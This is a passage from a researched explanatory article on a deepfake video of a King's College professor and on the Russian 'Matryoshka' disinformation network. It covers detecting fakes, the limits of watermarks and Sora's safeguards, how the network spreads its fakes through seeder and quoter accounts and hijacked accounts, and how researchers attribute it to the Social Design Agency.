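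Developers can instead score a recording piece by piece, or look for joins between sources, an approach that *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) discusses. But honest editors also cut and join speech. In *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tolerate harmless joins. It raised fewer false alarms on genuine edits, but it also missed more synthetic speech at one of the two settings they examined. Detectors trained on an earlier collection of partly fake speech had error rates of 24%, 51% and 24% on three newer collections, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*.

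### An illustrative example of false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 clips and 100 of them are fake. The detector misclassifies 5% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine clips, roughly the overall error rate in Müller and Choong's game.

The detector catches 95 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is 495. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged clips are therefore fake. At the 17% false alarm rate that AASIST had on most of Baroudi's meeting recordings, the detector would flag 1,683 genuine clips.

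The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious material. If half of 1,000 submitted clips are fake, it correctly flags 475 fakes and wrongly flags 25 real clips, so 95% of its flags are right. A detector's result therefore means little without some idea of how likely the clip was to be fake before it was tested.

### Finding the original recording

The simplest way to check a video like Read's is to look for the original footage, which requires no detector. The fake shows a real person in a real place and often gives a name and an institution. A reporter can run a reverse image search on a still from the opening seconds or look through the institution's video channels. If the original has the same clothes, background and first words but a different speech, somebody has changed the soundtrack.

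Searching for the original video works because the forger usually took the opening of the clip from a public source. Compression hardly matters because a blurry frame is still recognisable, and the method works whatever software made the voice and however much of the clip is fake. The original also shows what the person was really talking about, which persuades a doubtful reader far more than a detector's probability score.

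Failing to find the original recording proves nothing, because it may have disappeared or be a private clip that someone bought on Cameo. Some fakes never had an original. In December 2025, AI-generated videos on TikTok showed young Polish women calling for their country to leave the EU, the BBC reported, and no earlier recording of these women existed. A mismatch with an original also doesn't prove that AI was involved, or rule out an honest edit of a longer interview. Asking the speaker usually settles that. These checks take minutes at best, so they suit journalists better than people scrolling through their phones.

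### Consent checks, watermarks and provenance data

Companies that sell voice-cloning tools can try to prevent misuse or make it traceable. They can require users to show that the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed. The weakest check is a declaration by the user, which stops only users who are unwilling to lie. A stronger check requires the person to take part, for example by recording themselves and deciding who may use the cloned voice.

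A watermark is a signal in the audio or picture, visible or hidden, that identifies it as synthetic. Provenance data is a record of the file's origin, attached to the file. The main industry standard, C2PA, adds a digital signature so that others can detect tampering with the record. Such records are easy to lose, because a screen recording copies only the sound and pictures.

Barrington and colleagues see a more basic weakness in watermarks, which is that scammers will move to a generator that doesn't add them unless every generator does. Downloadable models make this worse because whoever runs one controls what happens to the output afterwards. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a clip is real. A university could sign its own videos with provenance data to help people confirm the original, but most viewers would never see the signature on a copy posted by an unknown account.

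### Sora 2 and its rivals

The BBC linked the recent increase in Russian fakes to Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI had released some months earlier, in September 2025. Sora's safeguards were fairly strict. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) lists the rules in force in March 2026. Users who wanted to make a video from someone's photograph had to declare that the person had consented. People could also register their own face and voice as a "character", choose who could use it and withdraw permission later. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not registered. Every video carried C2PA data and hidden signals, and many had a moving visible watermark.

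Some of these limits followed complaints. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed Sora within weeks of the launch after complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI also let representatives of dead public figures request that Sora not use those figures' likenesses. A block on public figures may do little to protect someone like Read, because a filter might not recognise him as a public figure.

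OpenAI published its list of rules on 23 March 2026 and announced the end of Sora the next day. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes growing concern about deepfakes before the closure, while Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) emphasises how much computing power Sora used when AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products. By December 2026 both closing dates had passed, so Sora's rules now restrain few forgers, if any.

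Its smaller rivals may never have had such rules. The BBC reported that countless apps had tried to win users from OpenAI by cutting prices or dropping safeguards such as watermarks. Arman Tuganbaev, a Russian AI expert, told the BBC that OpenAI tries to stop people making videos of specific individuals but that "second-tier apps will give you that option". The article doesn't name or count the apps, so it is unclear how common this is. It is plausible that apps would compete this way, though, and the downloadable voice models show that forgers have alternatives to OpenAI.

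Sora's rules would have made little difference to the Read video. King's had already filmed the professor, so the forger only needed to fake his voice.

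## How Matryoshka spreads its videos

Matryoshka spreads its fakes on X in two steps. An account called a seeder posts the fake. Another, called a quoter, then shares that post in replies to journalists, public figures and fact-checkers, asking whether it is real. VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024) describes this method, which the network had used in at least 90 operations since September 2023. The fake usually appears on the messaging app Telegram before it reaches X, and emails to newsrooms often follow.

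### From Telegram to X

In May 2024 the network circulated a fake report about the Eurovision Song Contest that carried the branding of the French news channel BFM TV. It appeared on a Russian-language Telegram channel at 10:07 on a Saturday. A seeder posted it on X at 12:39 the following Monday, about 50 hours later. For two other fakes that VIGINUM timed, the gaps were about 41 hours and nearly five days.

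VIGINUM knew of only one fake that had not started on Telegram. It concluded that the makers originally intended the material for Russian speakers, and that Matryoshka reused it cheaply against Western targets. The Telegram channels often posted identical text, sometimes under a heading that credited "our favourite subscribers". Atanasova and colleagues found three channels that posted the same picture within one second of each other, about 15 seconds after it first appeared on Telegram. Three independent editors would be very unlikely to do that by chance. VIGINUM suspects that outsiders supplied the material and may have paid the channels to run it.

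By 2025 the network's AI-generated material was appearing on more than 600 Telegram channels, according to Gilbert. These channels also help to persuade people outside Russia. A journalist who looks up a fake and finds it on several channels and a few Kremlin-aligned websites may think that a real rumour is circulating.

### Seeders and quoters

Two or three seeders usually post a fake on X within a few minutes of each other. Thirty to 45 minutes later, two or three quoters start replying to the latest post from each of their targets, averaging one reply every 45 seconds. They continue for several hours and target 50 to 150 accounts. On that timetable, the quoters would have started spreading the Eurovision fake shortly after one o'clock that Monday.

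A quoter poses as an ordinary user who wants an expert's opinion on something suspicious. This lets it pass on the fake without vouching for it, and puts the fake under a news organisation's post, where the organisation's readers may see it. Atanasova and colleagues, who call these accounts "pingers", followed one that was circulating a fake film poster about Zelensky. The account posted 128 replies within a few hours, aimed at more than 140 organisations.

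The accounts also switch roles. VIGINUM traced one that acted as a quoter in two operations and a seeder in three during two weeks of March 2024. Most accounts become inactive once they have served in both roles. Atanasova and colleagues think this rotation is meant to make the network harder for X to detect.

VIGINUM judged that people probably run the accounts by hand, based on the gaps between posts and on mistakes that software would be unlikely to make. One quoter pasted text that belonged to another. Operators also replied to an account called "unclelobs", apparently confusing it with the French magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*, and sometimes contacted the same target several times in a row. They approached the targets in each country in the same order, which suggests they were working from a list.

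Atanasova and colleagues counted more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries that Matryoshka had targeted. Nearly 70% of the targeted accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers. VIGINUM also found universities, investment funds and political parties among the targets, including Alternative for Germany, which the network's videos have promoted.

### Requests by email

Newsrooms receive similar requests by email. Atanasova and colleagues collected 221 messages that 20 organisations had received since August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens, nearly always used Gmail, and chose subject lines such as "Please check" and "Bedbug news". The messages contained 175 links to Telegram and 53 to X. They arrived on weekdays and stopped over the Ascension Day holiday in May 2024.

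On 29 February 2024 the German outlet CORRECTIV received a request written partly in Russian. The same day, CORRECTIV and three other organisations received the same message in English from another address. Someone had apparently sent a draft before translating all of it.

Some fact-checkers investigate what the network asks them to check. The New Arab's *Pro-Kremlin propaganda targets TNA sister publication Misbar, other MENA fact-checkers* (2024) describes a request on X to check a picture of graffiti in Paris, supposedly by the street artist Banksy. The graffiti showed Zelensky as a baby on the lap of the Nazi politician Joseph Goebbels. Misbar, a fact-checking site, investigated and published a full debunking two weeks later.

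### Why the network wants fact-checkers' attention

Atanasova and colleagues renamed the campaign Operation Overload to reflect its complexity, since it used private emails as well as public platforms. They believed its main purpose was to overwhelm fact-checkers and researchers with extra work, and its second was to reach a larger audience through the debunks. The security company Recorded Future (2024) similarly concluded that the network was "almost certainly" trying to overwhelm investigators and "very likely" hoping that they would accidentally carry its claims into mainstream debate.

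The early figures don't look much like an overload. The 221 emails average about 11 per organisation over some nine months. Atanasova and colleagues also counted nearly 2,400 posts aimed at the 800 organisations, about three each. Both counts are incomplete, and the network approached some newsrooms far more often than others, but a typical recipient could have ignored this many messages.

Fact-checkers disagreed about how much Matryoshka disrupted their work. A senior editor at Misbar told The New Arab that the requests had not affected its work. The head of fact-checking at BR24, a German public broadcaster's news service whose branding the network had copied, said that dealing with fake media content tied up staff. VIGINUM found that outlets that answered or wrote about the fakes then received many more requests, so the burden may fall mostly on those that respond.

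An email exchange provides more direct evidence that the network wants publicity. In February 2024 a CORRECTIV journalist replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the claims. The sender expressed respect for CORRECTIV's judgement, then asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". This would be a strange request unless the sender welcomed any coverage of the story. By June 2024, according to a news report on Nordot, fact-checkers had published more than 250 articles that mentioned the network's false stories.

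Atanasova and colleagues also charted posts about one fake over time. The posts peaked when fact-checkers debunked it, then stopped, although a few accounts posted it again weeks later. A network would behave this way if its goal were to have its fakes debunked. But interest in most stories fades after a few days anyway, and this was only one fake.

Files hacked from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm, offer some evidence of how propagandists present such coverage to their superiors. The firm is under Western sanctions, and researchers have linked it to Matryoshka. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, describes a folder that the firm prepared for Russia's Presidential Administration, containing reposts of a false story about Zelensky buying a yacht and attempts to debunk it. The firm apparently counted the debunks as evidence that its work was having an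 effect. However, the folder was about Doppelgänger, an operation best known for cloning the websites of Western news outlets, so it is only indirect evidence about Matryoshka.

VIGINUM put more weight on a different aim, discrediting the fact-checkers and news organisations. It thought finding an audience was secondary, partly because so few people saw the posts. In April 2024 the network sent one fake graffiti picture to 162 accounts, and eight days later the picture had 720 views. These aims are compatible, since one request can waste a journalist's time, earn some publicity and give the network a chance to embarrass whoever answers. By 2026 ISD believed the network was also seeking headlines that exaggerated its influence.

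### How the tag on Read fits

Mosolova reported that an account tagged Read in the fake video. The account behaved much like a quoter, which often mentions its target by name to get a reaction. If Matryoshka tagged him for that reason, it may have wanted him to object in public, because a real professor's complaint would make a news story, as his case did.

This is an inference, since nobody has published the post or established what else the account did. Read would also be an unusual choice, because the network mostly approaches people who report or check the news.

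The tag may have been automatic. When someone replies to a post on X, everyone mentioned in the original post is tagged too, and Atanasova and colleagues call the accounts tagged this way "collaterals". If the fake appeared under a King's post that mentioned Read, he could have received an alert without anyone choosing him. This would only be possible if he was tagged on X, and Mosolova doesn't name the platform. A stranger who recognised him might also have tagged him as a warning. Either a deliberate or an automatic tag would fit Matryoshka's method, but only a deliberate tag by the network would mean that it wanted Read to see the video.

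### Bought accounts and hired bots

Most of the seeders and quoters active between September 2023 and February 2024 seemed to come from a company that sells accounts. VIGINUM noticed that some had displayed the name of one such seller, WebMasterMarket, a few weeks before joining an operation. Many were several years old and had recently promoted cryptocurrencies. Others were new, with computer-generated profile pictures and no followers.

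The network also used stolen accounts. Of 100 accounts that Atanasova and colleagues examined, at least 20 were older accounts the network had repurposed, and some showed clear signs of hacking. One still had a photo of a teenager from Puerto Rico and posts in Spanish that ended in March 2014. More than nine years later, it began sending out fakes. An account like this looks less suspicious than a new one because it has a real person's history.

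A separate set of accounts likes and reposts the fakes, which makes them look popular. In *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined accounts that had reposted fake videos about voter fraud. Most of their posts advertised cryptocurrency schemes, and some promoted Chinese influence campaigns, including a deepfake of the Philippine president. DFRLab suggested that Russian and Chinese actors might be cooperating, though it had no evidence that their governments were.

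A simpler explanation is that both were customers of the same business. The accounts had also reposted Chinese-language adverts for fake engagement, as a company selling that service would. In their 2025 report, Atanasova and colleagues also described the amplification on X as hired.

In 2026 ISD recorded a Matryoshka post that had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. A post can spread quickly if a famous account shares it, but people would normally also comment on it, argue about it and keep sharing it. Researchers therefore look at the timing of the activity and whether the numbers of views, comments and shares are consistent.

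| What researchers saw | Why it is suspicious | How strong a sign it is |
|---|---|---|
| Every repost arrived within the same minute (ISD, 2025) | Real users see a post at different times | Strong, especially if it happens repeatedly |
| One repost a minute for hours (ISD, 2025) | People don't act at such regular intervals | Strong |
| A TikTok video had nearly ten times as many likes as views (ISD, 2025) | People normally see a video before they like it | Strong, unless the view counter was delayed |
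| 291 likes but no replies or reposts (DFRLab, 2024) | Popular political posts usually start some discussion | Moderate |
| 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments, from an account with two followers (ISD, 2026) | Few people had any obvious way to find the post | Moderate, since a platform can recommend a post to strangers |

ISD believes two different bot networks produced the first two patterns. The second pattern more closely resembles a post gradually becoming popular, and someone who checked only the totals would miss it. The ratio of likes to views is a weaker clue because most people who see a post do nothing. In the last example, the lack of comments and followers is more suspicious than the 405 likes.

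These signs show that the engagement is fake but not who paid for it, since anyone can buy likes for someone else's post.

### TikTok accounts that posed as journalists

Matryoshka expanded to TikTok in May 2025. ISD identified more than 60 of its accounts there between 26 May and 30 June. Over half claimed to work for Euronews, and others posed as journalists from Reuters, Politico and France 24, with profile pictures that looked like AI-generated professional headshots. The network usually asks journalists on X to look at its fakes, but on TikTok it pretended that journalists had made them.

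Gilbert reports that the first 13 accounts researchers found had 3 million views before TikTok intervened. Many of those views may have come from bots, and they were spread unevenly across the accounts. One fake Euronews journalist had nearly 300,000 views, while another account posted twice and received none.

### Bluesky, from borrowed names to stolen accounts

The impostor accounts that Fecher, Warren and colleagues tracked on Bluesky in early 2025 promoted right-wing German politics before that February's federal election. The people they impersonated often had no genuine account there, so anyone who looked up a political candidate or a member of a university's staff might find only the impostor.

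ISD found no bots supporting the network's Bluesky posts in the second quarter of 2025, and the posts averaged less than one like each. With so little engagement, the fakes depended on the borrowed names to convince viewers.

In April 2026 the network began taking over real people's Bluesky accounts. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports hundreds of victims, including journalists, professors and a Texas pollster. A professor at the Colorado School of Mines, who rarely posted and mostly wrote about natural resources, learned when the newspaper contacted him that his account had shared a fake news report blaming French aid to Ukraine for a shortage of police. A Hollywood filmmaker's account posted a video that used AI to make a Canadian police official appear to criticise Macron.

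Bluesky said nobody had breached its systems. It thought the hijackers had probably used login details leaked elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). Most of the accounts were old and dormant, which would have helped the hijackers because owners who never log in won't notice a strange post. Some active users learned of the hijacking only when Bluesky locked them out.

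Matryoshka was already using stolen accounts on X in 2023, although the Times called the hacking of real accounts an apparently novel strategy. The 2026 hijackings differed in scale and in the choice of victims. Joseph Bodnar of ISD told the Times that the hijacked accounts he usually saw on X were random and obscure, whereas the 2026 accounts belonged to people with some standing in their fields. A hijacked account comes with its owner's followers and past posts, which the network did not get by using Read's face and a copy of his voice in a video. Even so, the hijackers' posts averaged 50 views before Bluesky removed them.

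### The German campaign of 2026

ISD's study of 269 posts on X about Germany's state and municipal elections is the most detailed account of the network's routine. The posts appeared on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September 2026. Of the 269 posts, 103 referred to the September elections in general and 94 concerned the state of Saxony-Anhalt. The posts attacked the parties of the federal government and several others, but not Alternative for Germany or the BSW, which both oppose EU sanctions on Russia.

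Posts usually had a one-sentence claim, a fake news video or image, and a long string of tags. One post tagged 16 media organisations. The same account publishes the fake and brings it to journalists' attention, so the network doesn't need a separate account to quote the post.

All 269 posts appeared from Monday to Friday, between 9am and 9pm German time, and 61% appeared between 3pm and 7pm. They often came in bursts, about eight minutes apart. If the 21 active days had fallen at random, about six would have been at weekends, so the posting looks like a job with set hours. The schedule resembles that of the emails in 2024. The hours would suit an office in Moscow, which is an hour ahead of Germany in summer, but they would suit most of Europe too.

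The rule has exceptions. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes at least eight posts on X, each with two celebrity videos, on Friday 11 and Saturday 12 September. The network may have changed its hours for an American audience or been short of time before the elections.

Matryoshka also saves work by reusing material. One fake began with a Cameo clip of the actor James Marsters and opposed sending weapons to Zelensky. The network later posted the same video with a hashtag calling for the division of Germany. Sarah Jessica Parker appeared in a video against the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, on 1 September and was among the celebrities in the American videos less than two weeks later. A greeting such as "hello, I'm Alan Read" isn't specific to France, so the network could add a new speech to his clip for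 another campaign.

Twenty of the 31 media outlets that the network impersonated were German, but only seven of the 269 posts were in German and most were in English. ISD regards this as a failure to adapt to local audiences. German voters have good reason to doubt an English report from a German newspaper. English would make more sense if the network was also aimed at foreign journalists or Russian news outlets, which The Star reports cite such posts as if they came from the West.

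Other mistakes are careless. One post said a candidate from the left-wing party Die Linke belonged to the Greens. Another misspelled a candidate's name and carried a video about somebody else. A Spanish-language post called Germany's Free Democratic Party the "SvDP" instead of the FDP. That abbreviation matches the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, so the Spanish text was probably translated from Russian.

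ISD thinks such errors may come from automated writing and translation, while VIGINUM took the errors it found in 2024 as signs of manual work. Both could be right, because VIGINUM was looking at how the operators posted and ISD at how they prepared the material. Someone could translate a caption with software and then post it by hand without reading it.

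## How researchers tie the video to a Russian network

To blame the Russian state for the Read video, an investigator has to show that Matryoshka made it, that Matryoshka is a Russian operation, and that an identifiable organisation runs Matryoshka for the Russian government. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. There is strong evidence that Matryoshka is Russian, but the claim that it made this video depends on one company recognising familiar patterns. Several researchers name a Moscow firm, the Social Design Agency (SDA), as the organisation behind the network, but few have published their reasons.

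### Three kinds of evidence

Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) wrote *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* for Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications and the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The paper sets out a method for making such attributions and divides the evidence into three types: technical, behavioural and contextual.

Technical evidence means the traces that operators leave in computer systems and financial records. After the EU banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, ISD looked for websites that helped them evade the ban. Its analysts compared registration dates, servers and the account numbers that sites use to send visitor data to Google. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if at least two technical markers matched. Payment records can reveal more, but outside researchers rarely see them.

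Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. The story supposedly came from a propagandist's Telegram channel, but the state news agency Tass had published it before he did, which suggests that somebody was secretly coordinating it.

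Contextual evidence covers what a message claims, when it appears and whom it helps. It needs the most interpretation, because many people share the Russian government's views without working for it.

Smith and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone rarely shows who is responsible, because many methods are too common to identify anyone. In their experience, a robust attribution needs independent signs from at least two of the three categories. Investigators may withhold a name to protect a secret source or avoid a lawsuit, so cautious public wording doesn't always mean the evidence is weak.

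They recommend that investigators attach a defined level of confidence to each claim. In one scale they reproduce, "moderate" confidence means a probability of 40% to 59%, "high" means 60% to 79%, and anything above that is "very high". But they rate their own main case as "high", which they define as at least 80%. Two investigators who both report "high" confidence may therefore mean different probabilities.

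### What ties the Read video to Matryoshka

NewsGuard's only public reason for naming Matryoshka is that the video shares patterns with the network's other work. The public evidence is thin when sorted by Smith and colleagues' categories.

| Kind of evidence | What would help | What is public about the Read video |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Login records, payments, links to known accounts | Nothing |
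| Behavioural | Methods that few other groups use | A cloned voice on a genuine clip of an academic; an obscure account that tagged him |
| Contextual | A message and timing that suit one suspect | An attack on Macron and the EU, amid other Russian fakes about France |

The method and the message are different kinds of evidence, but they aren't really independent here, because anyone trying to imitate a Matryoshka video would copy both.

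The network's videos would also be easy to imitate. The Insider described how the network made videos of academics in December 2024, more than a year before the BBC's article. Suitable software is free, and King's had already published the clip. A Kremlin sympathiser could have made the video without any contact with the network. So could Storm-1516, which has used manipulated voices against French public figures. In that case the video would still be Russian, but NewsGuard would have named the wrong network.

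The resemblance is stronger evidence if few other people make such videos, but nobody has counted how many do. If outsiders made one for every nine of Matryoshka's, a randomly chosen video of this type would have a 90% chance of being the network's. If they made one for every two, the chance would be 67%. No imitator has come to public notice, which favours NewsGuard's answer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers would probably attribute a good imitation to Matryoshka.

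NewsGuard's analysts know the network's work well. Lee, Pfaller and Wolf (2026), writing for the company, described 20 fabricated videos and news reports that Matryoshka had pushed in two months, all promoting the redivision of Germany. People who see this much of it may notice small habits of editing or wording that an imitator would miss. NewsGuard hasn't said publicly whether it found any in the Read video. "Probably" describes the evidence fairly, and repeating the finding without that word would overstate it.

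Other attributions to Matryoshka have used similar reasoning, but with more material to compare than a single video. In July 2026 Antibot4Navalny told Euronews that a campaign about a divided Germany bore the network's hallmarks. That campaign included fake graffiti and falsified news reports on three platforms. The following month, according to The Insider, VIGINUM linked an operation against Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, to Matryoshka "with a high degree of confidence". The Insider had found eight fake news videos about him. VIGINUM is a government agency, so it may also have information that a private company doesn't.

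The case linking the Read video to Matryoshka would be stronger if the account that posted it had also posted known Matryoshka fakes, or if the clip had first appeared on one of the Telegram channels that usually carry them. Either discovery would make an outside imitator much less likely. X or another platform could also compare the account's login details with those of accounts it had already removed.

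### Why researchers think Matryoshka is Russian

The network's choice of targets is the most visible evidence of a link to Russia. Ukraine is almost always the main target, and The Star reports that the hijacked Bluesky accounts concentrated on France, a leading supporter of Ukraine, and on Armenia, where an election could move the country further from Moscow. ISD noted that the two German parties the network spared both want closer ties with Russia. A Kremlin supporter in any country might choose the same targets, but volunteers seem less likely to have kept this up for three years, across many elections, on a Monday-to-Friday schedule.

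VIGINUM relied more on the Russian-language Telegram channels where the fakes usually appeared first. It examined posts by three of them from February 2022 to May 2024 and found that they had posted more fakes since September 2023, when Matryoshka appeared on X. One channel referred business enquiries to an intermediary who advertised paid posts on a channel of his own. That fits VIGINUM's suspicion that outsiders paid the channels, but payments alone wouldn't identify the customer, since a channel could sell space to anyone. VIGINUM concluded only that the clues together suggested a foreign actor.

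The network left a small but useful clue in a Spanish-language post, where it abbreviated the name of Germany's Free Democratic Party as "SvDP". In DW's *Fact check* (2026), ISD's Pablo Maristany de las Casas treats this as a sign that Russian speakers were behind some of the posts. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, including many Ukrainians, so the abbreviation doesn't tie the posts to a particular government. Someone could also have planted it to incriminate Russia, but a Spanish post about politicians in Saxony-Anhalt would be a strange place to leave a clue for investigators.

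Technical evidence is rarer. Silent Push (2025), a cybersecurity company, examined disinformation websites that researchers had classed as part of Matryoshka and that targeted Moldova's September 2025 election. It found that many of them shared distinctive code with Absatz, a Russian news site registered with the state media regulator. Silent Push found the code nowhere else on the internet and thought a developer had most likely worked on both projects. The sites' makers might instead have copied the code from Absatz, or Absatz might run the sites itself.

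Someone imitating the network's videos wouldn't reproduce this kind of trace. But Silent Push kept the details of the code private for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the match. The match also matters only if the Moldovan sites belong to Matryoshka. And a shared web developer wouldn't show who ordered the voice clones.

The network has promoted a different explanation, that Ukraine runs it. *Stormkiller*, an investigation by Alethea, an American company that tracks online threats, describes a network of 77 accounts on X, some of which began spreading this idea in September 2024. One posted a video with Microsoft branding in which Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, supposedly called Matryoshka "a complex and dangerous project of Ukraine". Within half an hour of the video's publication, automated accounts had reposted it at least 76 times in under a minute.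 Higgins condemned the video as fake.

A Russian operator trying to shift the blame is a much simpler explanation than Ukraine staging Russian misconduct. Ukraine would have a conceivable motive, but the theory fits the network's behaviour badly, because Ukraine would have spent years telling its allies to stop sending it weapons and then exposed itself with an invented confession.

Julia Smirnova, a researcher at CeMAS, a Berlin centre that studies disinformation, told DW that "with a very high degree of probability" this was a Russian campaign. She thought private companies had probably carried it out for the state. DW added that nobody had yet definitively linked the campaign to the Russian state. Both statements are reasonable, because showing that an operation is Russian takes less evidence than showing who commissioned it.

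### The Social Design Agency and Doppelgänger

Ilya Gambashidze heads the SDA, which the United States, the EU and Britain have sanctioned for influence operations. The best known of these is Doppelgänger.

Doppelgänger fills its copies of news websites with false articles and uses bots to spread the links. By May 2024, its network on X had hundreds of thousands of fake accounts that had published millions of automated posts, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Doppelgänger also promotes its own news brands, the best known being RRN. Sergei Cristo's investigation for The Nerve (2026) draws on a hack of RRN that revealed interviews with more than 500 people from over 50 countries, some of whom didn't know they were helping a Russian operation. Cristo reports that ANO Dialog, a nonprofit set up by the Russian government, coordinates original news brands like RRN.

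Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a recent wave in which more than 50 fake people on X began posting on 7 October 2026, before elections in the United States and Israel and France's 2027 presidential race. Over 1,000 other accounts then shared their posts in unrelated conversations, an estimated 150,000 times in three days. Many of the links led through a chain of redirects to cloned versions of the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* and the Israeli site Walla!. The operators had registered the three sites' addresses 17 months earlier and kept them in reserve.

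Doppelgänger and Matryoshka both steal the names of news organisations, attack support for Ukraine and use one set of accounts to share another's posts. But Doppelgänger depends on automation and tries to draw readers to a website, while Matryoshka's early operators seem to have posted by hand and sent their fakes to journalists. Alethea treats them as separate operations in its October 2026 report, and has high confidence that the SDA and a partner company, Structura, run Doppelgänger. One company could still run both as separate campaigns.

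### The case that the SDA also runs Matryoshka

VIGINUM said in June 2024 that RRN and Matryoshka might share a video producer. It noted that RRN's campaign had already published fake news videos much like Matryoshka's. In March 2023, six months before Matryoshka appeared on X, a fake report imitating *Le Figaro* in a Facebook advert blamed the United States and Britain for sabotaging the Nord Stream gas pipelines. A similar *Le Figaro* fake about Israel followed in October.

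VIGINUM also pointed to documents published by *The Washington Post*, in which one of the Telegram channels that carried Matryoshka's fakes appeared repeatedly on the dashboards of an organisation called "Centre S". The newspaper thought Centre S might be linked to Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that supports the president. The administration was suspected of outsourcing some of its work to the SDA and Structura.

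Each step in this argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on many steps. The Insider reported that the channel had 440,000 subscribers, so a government office might have tracked it simply because it was popular. VIGINUM presented the idea of a shared producer as a hypothesis and said that no technical evidence connected Matryoshka to whoever made the material.

Alethea's *Stormkiller* investigation went further, attributing the 77 accounts to the SDA and to Matryoshka with moderate confidence. On the scale that Smith and colleagues reproduce, moderate confidence is close to an even chance, though Alethea may define the term differently. Some of the accounts began blaming Ukraine on or shortly after 4 September 2024, the day a US Department of Justice affidavit accused the SDA of running Doppelgänger. This timing suggests a link to the SDA, because people connected to it would have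 had a strong reason to respond so quickly. Other pro-Kremlin propagandists could also have responded, which may be why Alethea expressed only moderate confidence.

The most direct claim came in May 2026, when researchers at Clemson University, working with a group of volunteer monitors called the dTeam, attributed the hijacking of Bluesky accounts to the SDA and identified the campaign as Matryoshka. The New York Times article reprinted in The Star and the AFP report in Arab News both give this conclusion without the evidence for it. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) summarises the AFP report. All three depend on Clemson's judgement, so they don't independently confirm it.

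Smith and colleagues warn about such inherited attributions, which are only as reliable as the first investigator. Another example is *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, which states that the SDA is the main operator of both Matryoshka and Doppelgänger but offers no evidence. Recorded Future (2025) was more cautious, listing the two operations separately and describing both as at least partly funded by the Kremlin. In September 2026, months after Clemson's announcement, ISD still described Matryoshka only as "aligned with the Kremlin".

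The SDA is the best candidate named so far. It has the staff, the experience and the right client, and researchers working from different material have reached the same conclusion. But the public evidence for its involvement is much weaker than the evidence that it runs Doppelgänger, and an SDA employee's account or a payment record could still change this assessment.

### What the leaked SDA files contain

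Leaked files are the most likely source of such proof. A first set reached journalists in 2024. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen more, including project reports and screenshots of chats between SDA staff and officials of the Presidential Administration.

The files also cover activity outside social media. One describes how six people left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside mosques and cultural centres around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men over the attack. The file includes a list of the press coverage and previously unpublished photographs of the heads taken before the attack, which are good evidence that whoever wrote it had inside knowledge.

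Laine and colleagues never mention Matryoshka or its other names, Operation Overload and Storm-1679. This doesn't rule out a link to the SDA, because researchers invented those names and a company planning its own work would probably use different ones. The journalists also quote only some of the material. A file containing a script, budget or report for a fake that Matryoshka is known to have posted would be stronger evidence of a link, but their article describes no such match.

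One plan for 2026, a project called "AI News", comes fairly close to describing the Read video. The project was to produce hundreds of videos aimed at France for six social networks. That is consistent with the AI-generated attacks on Macron that were common that year, but the description could fit many kinds of propaganda and doesn't mention cloned voices or academics. Other files describe false stories claiming that the leaders of Ukraine and Armenia bought luxury property. These resemble Storm-1516's invented scandals more than they resemble the Read video.

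Many of the files also lack a clear author, so Laine and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a plan came from the SDA, the Presidential Administration or somewhere else.

### Who directs the work

The Presidential Administration's authority over the SDA is well documented. In the 2024 affidavit, an FBI agent testified that the company was under the administration's "direction and control". The chats leaked in 2026 are consistent with this. A user called "Kristin Kiler", whom a leaked spreadsheet identifies as the senior administration official Sofia Zakharova, oversaw funding and demanded to know why the SDA had kept notes of closed meetings. In one message she wrote that she was waiting for approval from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. Another user sent her updates on Gambashidze's movements. In May 2026 Britain's Foreign Office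 said the Kremlin had tasked and funded the SDA, and imposed sanctions on 49 of the company's workers, including translators and video makers.

In December 2024, The Insider instead reported that military intelligence (the GRU) and the Ministry of Defence ran Doppelgänger, citing an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV that had traced the operation's digital trail to the ministry. In October 2026 Lyndell, also writing for The Insider, named Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind the operation's European work.

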